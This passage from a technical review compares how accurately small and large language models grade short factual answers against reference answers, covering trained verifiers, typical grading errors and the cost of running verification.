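In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, Badshah and Sajjad (2024) got better results from a 7B model. They had Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B answer 100 questions from each of three datasets, then grade all the responses against a reference answer. Three graduate students also graded the responses. On TriviaQA, Mistral 7B's kappa with the students' majority verdict was between 0.79 and 0.89, depending on which model's responses it graded. Llama 3.1 70B's kappa was between 0.69 and 0.93. On average, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B were about equally good on all three datasets.

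Several differences could explain why Mistral did so much better here than in Thakur and colleagues' study. Badshah and Sajjad used a later release of the model and a different prompt, and gave their annotators less detailed rules. Their samples are also very small. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, four of Llama's 100 responses were wrong. Llama's own kappa as a verifier of the 100 responses was 0.88, which a single wrongly rejected response would produce. Mistral's was 0.85, which would result from a single wrongly accepted response.

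*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), a study of whether models decline to answer when they should, provides the best recent figures. Its verifier, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. The model graded responses to questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, using a version of the three-grade SimpleQA prompt. On 240 randomly chosen responses, it agreed with the final human-reviewed labels 97.1% of the time (kappa 0.95). Agreement was 95.4% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 83.8% for a rule-based program that looked for accepted names.

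Qwen was wrong on 7 responses and gpt-oss on 11, too small a difference to rank them. The second blind rater for these labels was Claude, also a language model, so some mistakes common to language models may have gone unnoticed. Moon also examined 60 responses on which Qwen and the rule-based program disagreed. Qwen was right on 87% of them and the program on 10%. Qwen was therefore wrong on about 13% of these responses, compared with 3% of the random sample. A developer with time to check only a few verdicts could start with those where the verifier and a string check disagree.

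Moon's figures include the third grade, "not attempted". Qwen and gpt-oss agreed on whether a response was a non-answer for 97.5% of about 3,300 responses. When both classified a response as an attempt, they agreed 98.2% of the time on whether it was correct. These rates are encouraging, although both verifiers could be wrong even when they agree.

Prompts also define a non-answer differently. The prompt in *Cortex* includes responses too vague to make a factual claim, while the one in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) counts even a random guess as an attempt. If the question is who scored against Argentina, "Some Dutch forward" could be a non-answer under the first prompt and a wrong answer under the second. If the pipeline leaves out non-answers, the choice of prompt determines whether this response can appear in a preference pair.

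Moon's verifier classified a response by its content, while the rule-based program checked the first sentence for an abstention phrase. For one model, switching between these methods changed the average score by 0.27, on a scale where a correct answer earns 1, a non-answer 0 and a wrong answer −3. A change that large would require about 9% of responses to move between "wrong" and "not attempted".

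### When the reference list is incomplete

A verifier can also appear less accurate than it is when the human labels rely on incomplete references. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) studies models that give a broader answer when they are unsure of the details. Its dataset, Granola-EQ, lists several correct answers to each question, from specific to general. For the author of *The Golden Gate*, the list is "Alistair MacLean", "a Scottish novelist" and "a novelist".

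The verifier was GPT-6 Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model. One annotator first graded each response from the reference list alone, and could then search the web if the list seemed insufficient or misleading. The annotator searched for 12 of the 136 responses and changed the labels of 8. On the 96 responses reserved for the test, the verifier agreed with 89.58% of the reference-only labels (kappa 0.805) and 92.71% of the final labels (kappa 0.866).

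The verifier's verdicts were the same in both comparisons, so agreement rose from 86 to 89 of the 96 responses only because the human labels had changed. Ellinger and Groh suggest that the lists omitted some valid broad answers, which the verifier recognised and the web search confirmed. Their prompt told the verifier to use well-established knowledge and to accept a true broader description even if the list did not include it. For example, the list for *The Golden Gate* has no entry for "a British writer", though that description fits MacLean.

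If this explanation is right, some of the verifier's apparent false positives were correct verdicts. A verifier told to use only the reference would probably have had higher measured accuracy against the reference-only labels, but it would have rejected correct responses and so produced worse preference data.

The difference is only three responses, and the one person who labelled the responses looked up fewer than a tenth of them, so it isn't a reliable estimate of how often references are incomplete. It is also unclear whether a small model would know enough to fill such gaps, since OpenAI does not publish the sizes of its closed models.

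In the table, the error rates for Thakur and colleagues' verifiers are estimates or lower bounds calculated from their published figures as described above. A dash marks a rate that cannot be calculated from the agreement figures.

| Verifier | Parameters | Questions | Reference standard | Agreement | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70B | TriviaQA | Thakur and colleagues: one person | pi 0.88 | 10% | 2% |
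| Llama 3 70B | 70B | TriviaQA | same | pi 0.88 | 12% | 1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | unpublished | TriviaQA | same | pi 0.87 | 9% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | TriviaQA | same | pi 0.77 | 19% | 4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 13B | TriviaQA | same | pi 0.74 | 23% | 3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70B | TriviaQA | same | pi 0.69 | 34% | under 1% |
| Mistral 7B | 7B | TriviaQA | same | pi 0.66 | at least 33% | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 8B | TriviaQA | same | pi 0.59 | at least 44% | – |
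| Llama 2 7B | 7B | TriviaQA | same | pi 0.47 | at least 50% | – |
| Gemma 2B | 2B | TriviaQA | same | pi 0.26 | – | – |
| Mistral 7B, later release | 7B | TriviaQA | Badshah and Sajjad: majority of three people | kappa 0.79–0.89 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70B | TriviaQA | same | kappa 0.69–0.93 | – | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30B, about 3B active | TriviaQA, PopQA | Moon: reviewed labels | 97.1%, kappa 0.95 | – | – |
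| gpt-oss-20b | 20B | TriviaQA, PopQA | same | 95.4% | – | – |
| GPT-6 Luna | unpublished | Granola-EQ | Ellinger and Groh: one person, references only | 89.6%, kappa 0.805 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Luna | unpublished | Granola-EQ | same, with web checks | 92.7%, kappa 0.866 | – | – |

### The mistakes verifiers make

Verifiers often accept a response that is too general, which is a false positive if the question requires the full answer. One TriviaQA question asks for the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey. The response "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" omits three of the numerals, so it is wrong under Thakur and colleagues' rules. GPT-4 Turbo rejected only 34% of the responses they classed as under-specified, and Llama 3 70B rejected only 23%. Both rejected more than 96% of responses that named a wrong person or thing. Accepting an under-specified response is sometimes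 defensible, since it is clear which Edward the Tudor response means.

The same leniency could do more damage with dates. Ellinger and Groh asked Ministral 3 3B when well-known people were born and died. 38% of its answers were correct in full, and 75% were correct when cut down to the year. More than a third of the answers therefore had the right year but a day or month that the reference did not support, and a verifier that checked only the year would accept them all.

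A response that is more specific than the reference can lead to a false negative or a false positive. For example, Albert Einstein was born on 14 March 1879. If the reference is just "1879", rejecting "14 March 1879" is a false negative and accepting "10 March 1879" is a false positive. Both dates match the year in the reference, so a verifier must either treat them alike or use its own knowledge. When scoring dates, Ellinger and Groh mark every answer that is more specific than the reference as incorrect, because the extra detail can't be checked against the reference. This avoids the false positives but produces some false negatives.

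A verifier can also mistake a hedged answer for a refusal. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), which used GPT-5-mini as its verifier, kept the SimpleQA rule that a hedged answer is correct if it includes the full reference answer and nothing false. If the reference answer is Wout Weghorst, "I think it was Wout Weghorst" is correct and "Possibly Virgil van Dijk" is wrong. A verifier that treats the first answer as a refusal produces a false negative if the pipeline counts refusals as rejected.

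A response that lists several candidates, such as "either Virgil van Dijk or Wout Weghorst", includes the right name without identifying it as the answer, so accepting it is a false positive. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B each accepted about 10% of the TriviaQA responses that named too many people or things. The prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* may encourage this mistake because it instructs the verifier to accept any response that "covers" the correct answer, and a list that includes the correct answer arguably covers it.

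A response may also give the right answer but add a false detail. For example, "Wout Weghorst, in the semi-final" names the right player but the wrong round, since he scored against Argentina in a quarter-final. Accepting this response is a false positive under the SimpleQA rules. *SimpleQA Verified* reports that correct responses often confuse its verifier when they add information or correct an assumption in the question. Rejecting one of these is a false negative.

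Other false negatives come from different ways of writing the same thing. In TriviaQA, the accepted answers to a question about Aberdeen's nickname include "The Granite City" and "Granite City". Llama 2 7B accepted the response "Granite City" when the references were in one order and rejected it when they were in another. Dates and units cause similar errors. If the reference is 1.73 metres, rejecting "173 cm" is a false negative, while accepting "1.73 feet" because the digits match is a false positive. *SimpleQA Verified* also found that its verifier had trouble grading approximately correct numbers, such as in a question about how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour.

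A verifier may rely on what it learned in training instead of the reference, as in Lee and colleagues' experiments with false references. Accuracy fell most on responses that matched the false reference. In one example, the verifier rejected "Lando Norris" although the reference named him. Such rejections are false negatives by the standard of the supplied reference. The problem was worse when the false reference named a famous person, about whom the verifier had presumably learned more. In a real pipeline, the same error could occur with facts that changed after the verifier's training, because a correct, updated reference would contradict what it had learned.

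*Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o favours its own knowledge when grading, and suggests, based on GPT-5.2's results in tasks other than grading, that the problem could get worse with stronger models. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5 was almost unaffected, which is more direct evidence, though for an earlier model.

### Prompt wording, reasoning and response length

Detailed instructions helped only the strongest of the verifiers that Thakur and colleagues tested. They compared four prompts, from about 45 tokens with no grading rules to about 300 tokens with rules and examples. As the prompt grew, GPT-4 Turbo and the newer 70B Llama models agreed slightly more with people. The other verifiers agreed less, perhaps because they could not follow several rules at once.

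Badshah and Sajjad also found that a more detailed prompt reduced agreement on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Mistral 7B's kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.56 and Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.77 to 0.66. The cause may have been the content of the added text rather than its length. It told the verifier to accept whatever is literally true about the real world and supported by public evidence, which requires judging truth from its own knowledge instead of matching the answer to the reference. When the prompt only asked for "True" or "False", Mistral's kappa was 0.71, almost the same as with the original prompt.

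Long prompts are not beyond every cheap model. Moon's 97.1% came from a version of the long SimpleQA prompt.

The content of the grading rules also affects which errors occur. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) told its verifier to accept a response if any part of it agreed with the correct answer, and to reject one that contradicted the correct answer or agreed with a supplied wrong answer. The response "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" could satisfy the rules for both acceptance and rejection. The verifier agreed with one human rater 90.2% of the time and with another 86.0% of the time, while the two raters agreed with each other 95.7% of the time. In preference data, the lenient acceptance rule risks marking half-right responses as chosen.

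Reasoning before the verdict can improve accuracy considerably. Lee and colleagues found that the thinking version of Qwen3 30B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, did better than the ordinary version on some datasets, even with true references. When the wrong responses were plausible alternatives to the true answer, thinking raised accuracy on SciQ from 91.7% to 99.2% (J from 0.83 to 0.98). On Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, accuracy rose from 95.7% to 98.7%. Thinking made no difference on FreshQA, which includes questions about fast-changing facts, because the ordinary version already reached 98.9%.

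A model's reasoning can affect its verdict only if it comes first. Badshah and Sajjad's main prompt asked for a verdict and then a brief explanation, so the explanation couldn't change the verdict. When they repeated the prompt five times, the explanations varied but the verdicts stayed the same. Such explanations may still help a person find out why the verifier went wrong.

There is less evidence on response length. The clearest case in Thakur and colleagues' data is the chat version of Llama 2 13B. Only 0.25% of its responses matched a reference exactly, although people marked 56.5% correct, which suggests that it nearly always added extra words. Llama 3.1 8B overestimated the chat version's score by 14 points and the base version's by only 2.25. It must have accepted at least 32% of the chat version's wrong responses and at least 8% of the base version's. Llama 3 70B also overestimated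 the chat version's score more than any other model's.

The chat model also gave more wrong answers than the base model, and those answers may have been harder to grade, so length is only one possible explanation. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the verifiers did well with true references even though the responses were full sentences, so length alone need not be a problem. Ellinger and Groh had their verifier grade only the first sentence of each response, partly to reduce the influence of extra text. They acknowledge that this can hide errors later in the response. In a preference pipeline, responses with such errors could therefore be marked correct.

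### How small is too small?

In Thakur and colleagues' results, no verifier below 70 billion parameters had a pi above 0.77, and every one of 8 billion or fewer except Llama 3.1 8B was at 0.66 or below. These results don't fit a simple size threshold between 8 and 70 billion, because Llama 2 70B did worse than both Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B. A model's generation evidently matters as well as its size, since Llama 3.1 8B did far better than Llama 3 8B, a slightly older model of the same size.

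Later results suggest a lower threshold. Chandak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B, when given a reference answer, agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other. Moon's verifier used only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token, though all 30 billion had to be held in memory and contributed to what it knew. A current general-purpose model of about 4 billion parameters may therefore be reliable enough on clear questions with good references. Gemma 2B failed badly, but it dates from 2024, and the table includes no current verifier with fewer than 20 billion total parameters.

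This makes 4 billion parameters a reasonable size to start testing from, but not an established minimum. Chandak and colleagues took their questions from academic subjects and kept only those with one specific answer. A model that does well on them could still misjudge under-specified dates, lists and half-right responses. Since few studies give *a* and *b* for newer models, a developer would have to measure both on a hand-labelled sample of the policy's own responses, with enough wrong ones to estimate *a*. If a verifier accepts 5 of 50 wrong responses, its measured *a* is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 21%.

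## Small models trained to be verifiers

A developer can also fine-tune a small model solely to compare responses with reference answers, using examples of right and wrong verdicts. Most work on these verifiers comes from maths and science, where developers had relied on rule-based programs to score benchmarks and supply rewards for reinforcement learning. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), more than 99% of the responses that three such programs accepted were correct. But recall, the share of correct responses accepted (1 − *b*), fell to 78% on a set of hard maths problems and below 60% on general science questions. Two families of trained verifiers from 2025, xVerify and CompassVerifier, were meant to recognise more correct answers, and both also cover factual questions.

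### Training xVerify

In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) first had 19 language models answer questions from 24 datasets. Their eight prompts varied in whether they included worked examples, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and required a fixed phrase at the end. This produced 191,600 responses to four types of question: multiple choice, maths, classification, and short answers such as names and dates.

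The training set contained 36,941 responses. GPT-4o graded each one twice against the reference answer, with a different prompt each time. People checked only the harder maths problems and the responses on which GPT-4o's two verdicts differed. If GPT-4o made the same mistake twice on a factual question, the mistake stayed in the training data. People labelled every response in the test data.

Chen and colleagues then added harder cases. They renumbered the options in multiple-choice questions and inserted or removed wrong options. For maths, GPT-4o rewrote answers in equivalent forms, such as 2.7 × 10³ for 2700. They also reworded the sentence that states the answer, for example from "The answer is B" to "The most appropriate answer is B". None of these steps adds another name for the same person or place, such as "Jicheng" for "Peking".

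The additions brought the training set to 43,204 responses, of which 8,285 were short answers. Only 1,913 came from Chinese SimpleQA, the training dataset whose questions are closest to those in SimpleQA.

Chen and colleagues trained 14 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters with QLoRA, which stores a model's original weights at low precision and trains only a small number of added weights. One pass through the data was enough. The verifier receives the question, the full response and the reference answer, and returns "Correct" or "Incorrect" without any reasoning. Under the prompt's rules, the verifier grades the final answer if a response contains several, and rejects the response if it is unclear which one is final. "Either Virgil van Dijk or Wout Weghorst" is therefore incorrect.

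### xVerify against GPT-4o

Chen and colleagues used two test sets. The first has 6,122 responses from the same models and datasets as the training data. The second has 6,468 responses to questions from seven other datasets, some of them from four models that were not in the training data. The table gives accuracy in per cent. CompassJudger, a model trained to evaluate responses in general, did best among the other methods.

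| Verifier | Familiar datasets: all | Familiar: short answers | New datasets: all | New: short answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify 0.5B | 96.85 | 97.49 | 95.53 | 97.00 |
| xVerify 3B (Qwen version) | 97.27 | 97.23 | 96.23 | 97.63 |
| xVerify 7B | 97.50 | 97.32 | 96.37 | 97.49 |
| GPT-4o | 96.39 | 96.20 | 96.18 | 97.49 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 96.95 | 96.63 | 95.92 | 97.42 |
| CompassJudger 32B | 91.69 | 96.11 | 92.04 | 96.86 |

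Chen and colleagues report that the 0.5B model beats every method except GPT-4o, and that the 3B model beats GPT-4o too. The overall figures support both claims, but the margins are small. On the familiar datasets, the 0.5B model beat GPT-4o when GPT-4o was prompted to give its verdict directly. On the new datasets, the 0.5B model lost to GPT-4o with either prompt, and the 3B model beat GPT-4o's direct verdicts by about three responses out of 6,468.

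The differences are just as small for short answers. Out of 1,435 from the new datasets, the 0.5B model misjudged 43, GPT-4o 36 and the 3B model 34. Size mattered more in maths, where the 0.5B model's accuracy on new datasets was 91.9%, compared with 94.8% for GPT-4o.

Chen and colleagues do not report *a* and *b*, but they do report F1, which combines precision and recall. If $F$ is the F1 score and $E$ is the share of verdicts that are wrong, then the share of all responses that are both correct and accepted is

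$$T = \frac{F\,E}{2(1-F)}.$$

On short answers from the new datasets, the 0.5B model has an $F$ of 0.9695 and an $E$ of 0.030, so $T$ is about 0.48. Even if all 43 errors were of the same kind, neither *a* nor *b* could be above 6%. The model is far better than the untrained small models of 2024.

### Training CompassVerifier on disputed answers

For *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) concentrated on responses that are difficult to grade. They collected about 1.3 million responses from more than 50 models and had three Qwen2.5 models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, grade each one. If all three agreed, the researchers discarded the response as too easy. DeepSeek-V3 then graded the remaining responses several times, with different prompts and with reasoning before each verdict. Responses on which its verdicts agreed became training data.

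People labelled about 5,000 of the responses that were still in dispute. Most were wrong, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that language models tend to accept too many answers. After removing near-duplicates, they kept 2,817 responses as a test set called VerifierBench.

Most of the training labels therefore come from DeepSeek-V3. Using several prompts removes verdicts that change with the wording, but not mistakes the model makes every time.

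The filtered responses supplied 54,420 training examples. Liu and colleagues added 24,294 synthetic ones based on recurring verifier mistakes, which experts had identified by checking 5,000 labelled responses and explaining the wrong verdicts. One common mistake was to reject a response that gave a single answer when the reference listed several acceptable ones. Another 18,118 examples contained formulas that DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten in equivalent forms. The researchers also reworded the grading prompts and cut out parts of long responses so that the verifier would not depend on one format.

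They then fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Training on the ordinary examples alone gave the 7B model an average accuracy of 84.0% on VerifierBench, and adding the two sets of extra examples raised it to 87.5%.

CompassVerifier returns A for correct, B for incorrect or C for invalid. It returns C when the response is cut off, repeats endlessly or is a refusal, or when the question or reference has obvious defects. A preference pipeline could leave these responses out instead of counting them as rejected. But C does not match "not attempted" in the SimpleQA prompt. The labelling rules treat an outright refusal as invalid, but they treat a response that reasons at length and then concludes that the question is unanswerable as incorrect. The grade for "I don't know" may therefore depend on what the policy wrote before it.

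### Knowledge is easier to verify than maths

The next table gives accuracy on VerifierBench in per cent, with invalid responses counted as incorrect. The last column covers responses with short-text reference answers from all four domains.

| Verifier | Knowledge | Maths | General reasoning | Science | Short-text answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier 3B | 87.9 | 76.3 | 88.9 | 86.8 | 78.8 |
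| CompassVerifier 7B | 92.8 | 79.4 | 89.9 | 87.9 | 87.6 |
| CompassVerifier 32B | 95.1 | 84.1 | 92.1 | 91.8 | 88.4 |
| xVerify 0.5B | 87.1 | 61.7 | 84.0 | 86.3 | 64.7 |
| xVerify 8B | 86.1 | 64.3 | 84.3 | 88.7 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.0 | 66.6 | 85.4 | 88.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o | 79.8 | 63.9 | 78.7 | 83.2 | 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.8 | 53.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 65.0 |

All the trained verifiers did much better on knowledge than on maths, and all of them beat GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on knowledge. The comparison with Qwen2.5 7B is less fair, because a response entered the benchmark only if the three Qwen2.5 models disagreed about it, so at least one of them was wrong about every response. GPT-4.1 had no part in the selection, but CompassVerifier was trained on examples from the same collection of responses as the test, which still gave it an advantage over GPT-4.1.

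Despite its name, the knowledge column is also a limited measure of how well verifiers judge short factual answers. It covers 387 responses, and only 97 in the whole benchmark answer SimpleQA questions. xVerify 0.5B scored 95.7% on multiple-choice questions, which make up almost a third of the benchmark. On the 354 responses with short-text references, it scored only 64.7%, about what a program that rejected every response would have scored.

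By the formula above, the F1 scores imply that CompassVerifier 7B accepted about 83 correct short-text responses, GPT-4.1 about 55, and xVerify 0.5B about 36. xVerify 0.5B therefore rejected more than half of the correct responses, and GPT-4.1 rejected at least a third.

The same 0.5B model thus scored 97% on one set of short answers and 65% on another. VerifierBench includes only disputed responses, and some of its short-text answers come from reasoning puzzles, so the lower figure understates how well the model would do in a typical pipeline. The higher figure may overstate it if the policy's responses differ from the training data.

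### VerifyBench and its hard set

*VerifyBench*, a benchmark from outside both projects, has a standard set and a hard set, both labelled by human annotators. The hard set contains responses on which strong models disagreed. GPT-4o scored 72.6% on it, which is weak because most of those responses are wrong, so a verifier can score nearly as well by rejecting almost everything. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) reports that exact match, which rejects nearly every full-length response, scores 70.8% on the hard set and 50.6% on the standard set.

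The reported scores for two trained verifiers are lower on the hard set than on the standard set. xVerify 8B drops from 92.0% to 83.1%, and CompassVerifier 32B from 92.6% to 87.9%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini, a small general-purpose model, drops from 96.3% to 90.3%.

The paper that introduced the benchmark concludes that smaller verifiers in particular still have considerable difficulty. Liu and colleagues' results on the hard set include one verifier with fewer than 3 billion parameters, xVerify 0.5B. Judging by the exact-match score, about 29% of the responses are correct, so *a* and *b* can be estimated from accuracy and F1.

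| Verifier | Accuracy | F1 | *a* (estimate) | *b* (estimate) | J (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify 0.5B | 77.9% | 66.2% | 20% | 26% | 0.54 |
| xVerify 8B | 83.2% | 70.7% | 11% | 31% | 0.58 |
| CompassVerifier 3B | 87.4% | 77.4% | 7% | 26% | 0.67 |
| CompassVerifier 7B | 88.1% | 79.0% | 7% | 23% | 0.69 |
| CompassVerifier 32B | 89.7% | 81.1% | 4% | 24% | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.8% | 62.2% | 6% | 49% | 0.46 |
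| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.4% | 39.8% | 24% | 61% | 0.15 |

Every trained verifier missed about a quarter or more of the correct responses. CompassVerifier 32B accepted fewer wrong responses than the 3B and 7B models, but the 7B and 32B models were not much better than the 3B model at recognising correct ones. These error rates, too, are for disputed responses and would be lower in an ordinary sample.

The table shows each verifier's results with the prompt that suited it. With the benchmark's own prompt, CompassVerifier 3B lost only about one point, while Qwen2.5 72B, which was not trained as a verifier, fell from 78.5% to 63.0%. The xVerify models did not follow the instructions in the benchmark's prompt, so Liu and colleagues could not score them. xVerify may therefore not follow a rule that a developer adds to its prompt, for example that "December" is not enough when the reference is "December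 20".

A different benchmark, also called *VerifyBench*, covers maths, physics, chemistry and biology. Trained verifiers were more accurate there too, but Qwen2.5 7B, which was not trained as a verifier, accepted 92% of the correct maths responses, along with many wrong ones. Its false negative rate on maths was about 8%, compared with an estimated 61% on the hard set of the first benchmark, so an error rate measured on one set of responses can be badly wrong for another.

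### Labels and test questions

xVerify learned mostly from GPT-4o's verdicts and still outscored GPT-4o on the familiar datasets. This is possible because people settled the cases in which GPT-4o contradicted itself, and because fine-tuning teaches a verifier the conventions behind the labels. Some of its advantage may therefore come from knowing those conventions.

Chen and colleagues told their annotators to require strict string matching for names, places and dates, which matters a great deal for factual questions. Under that rule, "Jicheng" would be wrong if the reference were "Peking", and so would the misspelling "Wout Weghorts". If the annotators followed the rule closely, a verifier that recognised valid variants would have lost accuracy on the test. GPT-4o's labelling prompts required only agreement in content and meaning, so the training and test labels may not follow quite the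 same convention.

Some of the new datasets in Chen and colleagues' second test were also closely related to the training data, which included the Chinese counterpart of SimpleQA and the original MMLU, whose questions were rechecked to make MMLU-Redux. The 8B version of xVerify scored 97.3% on the familiar datasets and 96.5% on the new ones, but it did worse on tests that other groups built. Zhao and colleagues report that it scored 92.0% on the standard set of VerifyBench, 80.8% on VerifierBench and 80.2% on SCI-VerifyBench, a set of science questions. These tests may be harder as well as less familiar, so the drop may not be entirely due to poor generalisation.

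Liu and colleagues made sure no response was in both their training and test sets, but they acknowledge that they had few ways to test CompassVerifier on unfamiliar material. They also left out numerical answers whose acceptable margin was unclear, so VerifierBench doesn't test how a verifier handles an approximate answer to a question such as how many stars Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour.

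### Newer verifiers

*CoSineVerifier* (2025) presents a verifier that can run calculations and convert units before it gives a verdict. It is trained with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, with extra examples of rare and difficult cases. In results collected by Zhao and colleagues, the 4B version with tools scored 96.6% on the standard set of VerifyBench, 91.9% on the hard set and 89.7% on SCI-VerifyBench, beating a 32B version without tools on all three. Such tools would help a verifier recognise that 173 cm equals 1.73 metres, but not that "Jicheng" is a former name of Beijing.

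General-purpose models have also improved. With an ordinary prompt and no special training, GPT-5.4-Mini averaged 91.0% across the two VerifyBench sets, SCI-VerifyBench, and VerifierBench. CompassVerifier 32B averaged 89.4% and xVerify 8B 84.0%. CoSineVerifier's 4B model beat GPT-5.4-Mini on each of the three sets for which it has a score, so training a small verifier can still be worthwhile. But the trained verifiers of 2025 are not necessarily more accurate than a cheap general model of 2026.

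Zhao and colleagues improved GPT-5.4-Mini's verdicts without changing its weights. Their system, AutoVerifier, runs the model on 5,000 responses with known labels and groups its recurring errors. It then writes a rule for each group, with examples and counterexamples. Rules that a program can apply become code, and the others become instructions in the model's prompt. The system adds code only if it causes no new errors on the 5,000 responses. When AutoVerifier grades new responses, the code runs first, and the model grades only those the code doesn't cover.

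Together, the rewritten prompt and the code raised average accuracy from 91.0% to 93.1% and cut the number of calls to the model by 32%. The prompt alone raised accuracy only to 91.3%, so most of the gain came from the code.

Zhao and colleagues designed the system for cases where the right verdict depends on an unstated convention. For example, 1 + 3.14 is not an exact answer if the reference is 1 + π, but it may be acceptable in an applied problem. Factual questions have similar conventions about dates, partial names and rounded numbers. A developer can also read and edit written rules more easily than a trained model's learned behaviour. However, the four benchmarks consist mainly of maths, science and reasoning questions, so it remains untested whether such rules would reduce errors on names and dates.

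## What verification costs with small and frontier models

Providers of language models usually charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of one. They set one price for the tokens a model reads and a higher one for the tokens it writes. A set of verdicts therefore costs

$$C = N\,(t_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + t_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}})$$

where $N$ is the number of verdicts, $t_{\text{in}}$ and $t_{\text{out}}$ are the tokens the verifier reads and writes for each one, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per token.

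Suppose a developer samples 8 responses to each of 50,000 questions, which makes 400,000 verdicts. With a short prompt, each verdict takes about 400 input tokens. A verifier that answers immediately writes about 5 tokens, and one that reasons first might write 500. The job takes 160 million input tokens and either 2 million or 200 million output tokens. At \$4 per million input tokens and \$20 per million output tokens, the direct verdicts cost \$680 and the reasoned ones \$4,640.

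Those prices were a promotional rate that OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol in late September 2026 and promised only until 21 November. The table shows what the same job costs with that model and three newer ones.

| Model | Input, per million | Output, per million | Direct verdicts | Reasoned verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | \$10.00 | \$50.00 | \$1,700 | \$11,600 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | \$4.00 | \$20.00 | \$680 | \$4,640 |
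| GPT-6 Sol | \$2.00 | \$10.00 | \$340 | \$2,320 |
| GPT-6 Luna | \$0.10 | \$0.50 | \$17 | \$116 |

Luna costs a hundredth as much as Astra. Even if Luna reasons before every verdict, it costs about a third as much as GPT-6 Sol answering directly. Reasoning considerably raised Qwen3 30B's accuracy in some of Lee and colleagues' tests, so a developer could try a cheap model with reasoning before paying for a larger one.

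Long grading instructions add to the bill because the verifier reads them with every answer it checks. Another 1,000 tokens of rules and examples would cost \$1,600 at GPT-5.6 Sol's ordinary input price. OpenAI charges a tenth of that price for text stored from an earlier request, which would cut the extra cost to about \$160 plus a small charge for storing the text. OpenAI also lists half-price rates for the three GPT-6 models.

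An open-weight model, which a developer can download and run, has no single list price. The developer can estimate its cost from the computation it needs, which is roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. A verifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations for the direct verdicts. A rented processor that sustained 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in 3.6 hours and cost about \$7, assuming a rent of \$2 an hour. Setting it up could easily cost more than the \$10 saved by not using Luna.

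A better reason to run an open-weight model is that the developer can train it. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform and no longer accepts new users, so a new customer cannot fine-tune one of its cheap models as a specialised verifier like xVerify.

Looking up evidence costs far more than comparing an answer with a reference. OpenAI charges \$10 per 1,000 web searches, plus the cost of the tokens the model reads from the results. Excluding those tokens, searching once per response would cost \$4,000, and searching once per question would cost \$500.

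### Verification compared with generation

The policy's responses also cost money, and can cost much more than verifying them. Chandak and colleagues compared the total cost of testing 17 models on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro using multiple-choice questions and using free-form answers that a verifier matched to the reference. Free-form testing cost no more than multiple choice with DeepSeek-V3 as the verifier, and could cost less with the smaller Llama 4 Scout.

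Response length explains this. When given a list of options, the models often solved the problem first, found that their answer was not listed, and then tried again or went through the options one by one. Free-form answers were shorter, which saved roughly enough to cover the cost of matching them. Chandak and colleagues expect matching to remain a small part of the cost as models spend more computation on each answer.

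Verification adds little to the cost of generating responses only when the responses are long. If a policy at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices reads 50 tokens and writes 1,000 for each response, the 400,000 responses cost \$8,080, and direct verdicts on the final answers add about 8%. If the policy writes only a name, at 10 tokens per response, the responses cost \$160 and the verdicts cost more than four times as much. Short factual questions often have answers this short.

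Verification can also account for most of the cost when the policy is much cheaper than the verifier. Generating the 1,000-token responses at Luna's prices would cost \$202, less than a third of the \$680 for GPT-5.6 Sol's direct verdicts.

### Rules first, then a small model

A string check takes almost no compute, so a pipeline can use one first and call a model only for answers the check cannot settle. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to maths. They had a rule-based program check a model's answers to problems from a large training set, then had two language models re-examine the 226,000 responses it rejected. Both models judged 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, to be correct. People checked 200 of those and found that the models had misjudged one.

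The program failed most often when the response or the reference contained ordinary language, which suggests that such programs would do badly on names and descriptions. Xu and colleagues therefore trained a small verifier, TinyV, to look for correct answers among the program's rejections. Gupta and Joshi report that TinyV has 1.5 billion parameters and makes each training step 6% longer, while another combination of rules and a model added 25.7% to training time. They also note that nobody has reported how often TinyV accepts wrong answers.

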